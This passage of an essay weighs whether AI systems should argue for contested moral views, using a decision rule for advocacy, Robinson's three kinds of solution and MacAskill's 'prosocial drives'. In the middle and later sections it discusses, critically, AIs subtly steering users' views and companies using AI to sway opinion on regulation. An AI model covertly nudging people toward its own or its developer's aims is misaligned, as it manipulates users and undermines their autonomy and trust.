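Defenders of advocacy can reply that eugenics depended on bad science, such as the belief that "feeble-mindedness" passed from parent to child in a simple way, and that an AI that checked its facts would have been more careful. But the experts of the time thought they had checked their facts, and nobody could give them a list of their errors.

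A better reply is that eugenicists wanted doctors to do something irreversible to people who hadn't agreed to it, whereas someone who gives up chicken for a bad reason loses a food they like and can go back to eating it next week. An AI could reasonably require much less certainty to argue that people should stop doing something than to argue that they should injure someone. This reply works better for meat than for abortion, where a person who acts on bad advice in either direction may be unable to undo the decision.

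### A rule for deciding

These considerations can go into a simple rule. Suppose an AI argues for a view that has a chance p of being right. For each person it persuades, it does an amount of good B if the view is right and an amount of harm C if the view is wrong. Either way there is a cost A to autonomy, because some people will adopt the view without understanding it. The expected value of persuading one person is:

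pB − (1 − p)C − A

If a balanced answer persuades nobody, its value is zero. Advocacy is then better whenever the expression above is greater than zero, which means:

p > (C + A) ÷ (B + C)

| Benefit if right (B) | Harm if wrong (C) | Cost to autonomy (A) | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the AI needs to be at least 60% sure. Without the loss of autonomy, the threshold would be 50%. In the second row, a mistake would do three times as much harm, so the threshold rises to 80%. In the last row, the loss of autonomy is as large as the benefit, so even certainty isn't enough.

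The third row is closest to how an animal advocate might see factory farming. One person who stops eating chicken spares a great many birds if chickens matter morally, and gives up some enjoyable meals if they don't. An AI that was only 12% sure that chickens matter would then have reason to argue against eating them.

That should make people uneasy about the rule. Suppose an opponent of abortion sets p at 13%, the share of philosophers who consider abortion impermissible, and thinks that saving a fetus with a right to life matters ten times as much as sparing a woman an unwanted pregnancy. Then, according to the same row, an AI should argue against abortion. Most people would dispute that ratio, but then they can't expect everyone to accept the ratio for chickens. When the stakes are this unequal, the choice of B and C matters far more than the evidence about who is right.

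### What the rule leaves out

Under this argument, the bar for advocacy is the same whether an AI persuades one person or a billion, but it should probably be higher for a billion. When people all get a view from the same source, they share its mistakes and are less able to correct each other, so the harm per person grows with the number persuaded.

The rule also leaves out everyone who hears the argument and rejects it. Suppose the AI persuades one listener in 20. For each person it persuades, 19 others reject the argument, and some of them may trust the AI less about other things. If the harm is 0.02 for each of the 19, the total is 0.38. Adding that to the numerator in the first row raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.79.

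Some of the damage could be political. In *The importance of AI character* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research nonprofit Forethought, warn of a backlash if an AI's character encodes the values of a single company, ideology or country, or if people merely think it does. They suggest that a government might even nationalise the company behind the AI. A milder backlash could still hurt the cause the AI was arguing for. If voters came to see chatbots as vegan propaganda, politicians who wanted stricter rules for farms might find it harder to win support.

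The biggest omission is who decides the value of p. Nobody can measure it for a contested moral question, so the AI's developer would have to estimate it. A vegan engineer might say 0.95 and a poultry farmer 0.05. Companies would also be most tempted to argue for the views they were surest of, including any they were overconfident about.

Overconfidence can turn a good policy into a harmful one. The bar in the second row is 0.8, so a company that believes it is 90% likely to be right will go ahead. If it is right only 70% of the time on questions like this, the expected value for each person persuaded is 0.7 − 0.9 − 0.2, or −0.4. The eugenicists of 1927 were so sure of their views that they would have cleared almost any bar by their own estimate.

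A company may also be dishonest about its estimate. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* suggests that a company could give its AI supposedly beneficial aims in order to gain influence, for instance by steering public opinion on regulation.

### Aiming at the truth or at a fair compromise

A developer might avoid having to estimate p by looking for an answer that people on both sides can accept. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, explains why it is hard to say whether this would be right. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, there is a truth to find. If Carla wants to go skiing on holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there isn't, and they need a compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either approach. Robinson describes three kinds of solution:

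- A *moral solution* applies a moral theory or principle, whatever the people affected happen to think.
- A *compromise solution* uses their views to find an outcome that is fair or acceptable to them.
- An *epistemic solution* treats their views as evidence about what is morally true.

Suppose an AI plans the lunches at a school where 30% of parents think it is wrong to serve factory-farmed meat. With a moral solution, it might decide that these parents are right and stop serving meat. With a compromise, it might serve meatless lunches on three days out of ten. With an epistemic solution, it might conclude that there is a 30% chance that serving the meat is seriously wrong. If it also thought that the children would lose little by eating lentils instead, it might stop serving meat as a precaution.

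The epistemic solution can therefore lead to the same menu as the moral one, against most parents' wishes. It works much like the decision rule, since a 30% chance is well above the threshold of 0.11 in the third row. Robinson gives a similar example about a couple who disagree over whether they must give their holiday money to charity. An AI that thought each of them equally likely to be right might tell them to give it away, because failing in a serious duty would be much worse than giving up a holiday needlessly.

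Arguing for a known answer is a moral solution, which Robinson considers the weakest of the three kinds. Designers who pick a theory that others reject may well pick the wrong one, while those who use only principles that everyone accepts have nothing to go on where people disagree. Neither of the other two kinds, epistemic solutions and compromises, is clearly better than the other. Robinson thinks a good solution has to be both morally acceptable and acceptable to the people affected, so developers can't simply choose an epistemic solution for truth or a compromise for acceptance.

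Robinson proposes choosing whichever design carries the least moral risk, which depends on how likely the design is to go morally wrong and how much would be lost if it did. The quality of the evidence greatly affects that risk. An AI that worked out a compromise on healthcare from people's Amazon purchases could be riskier than one that looked for the truth in the views of moral philosophers. With better information about what people wanted, the compromise might be safer.

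This framework is mainly about AI that makes decisions. A chatbot that gives advice has an easier task, because it can describe its users' disagreement without settling it. The school needs a single menu, but a million people who ask about eating chicken can each act on their own conclusion.

However, compromise is especially flawed in this case because a fair deal between parents who eat meat and parents who don't leaves out the chickens, who have far more at stake than either group. Robinson sets aside the question of whose interests count, which is most of what people disagree about when it comes to factory farming.

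### Helping people reflect without promoting a theory

In an interview with the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, MacAskill describes a range of possible AIs, from one that does whatever its owner wants, like a hammer, to one with goals entirely of its own. He would like something in between, with a few broad and uncontroversial "prosocial drives", meaning tendencies to act for the good of others. If someone brought it an ethical dilemma, it would help them reflect on their values, but it would not tell them that Kant's moral theory is true. MacAskill thinks telling them that would be a mistake at the moment.

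Forethought describes a financial adviser who mentions that a client could leave money to charity and explains how that would affect the client's tax. It recommends that companies publish their models' drives and keep them uncontroversial. An AI should not look for opportunities to expand or restrict access to abortion, for instance, because many people would see either as harmful. Companies could in principle find out what is uncontroversial by asking all users how they would want models to behave in every situation, including in other people's conversations.

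The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that many people find it creepy for an AI to weigh their request against a plan to make them better people. Users might accept this from a model that shared their values, but if people with very different commitments had trained it, users would wonder how it was subtly changing its answers to steer them. MacAskill replies that the AI's aims could be very broad, and that it could nudge people mainly towards things they would endorse on reflection.

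Even so, the AI would favour somebody's values. A reminder about charity seems harmless to most people, but someone who believes an inheritance belongs to the family may see it as pressure. Someone at the company also has to decide what counts as uncontroversial, just as OpenAI has to decide which moral questions are settled.

Animal advocates could instead complain that MacAskill's position is too timid. Opposition to slavery was controversial in 1787, so an AI with only uncontroversial drives would not have opposed it, and a similar AI today would not oppose factory farming. Asking all the users wouldn't solve this, because they would not have included enslaved people and will never include chickens. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss "compromise alignment", which looks for AI behaviour that a broad coalition of those with hard power can accept. They propose it partly to prevent conflict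 between countries, and it may do that well, but the victims in the strongest examples of a known answer have no hard power.

Helping users reflect could still protect the people they might harm. A merchant who asked about investing in a slave ship would have heard how the crew treated the captives, and the AI might have asked whether he would accept the same treatment for his own children. He might have invested anyway. If the AI was right about slavery, this would have been a slower way to end it than open advocacy. But if a doctor in 1927 had asked the same AI about sterilising a patient, it would also have presented the patient's side and asked what would follow if the science turned out to be wrong.
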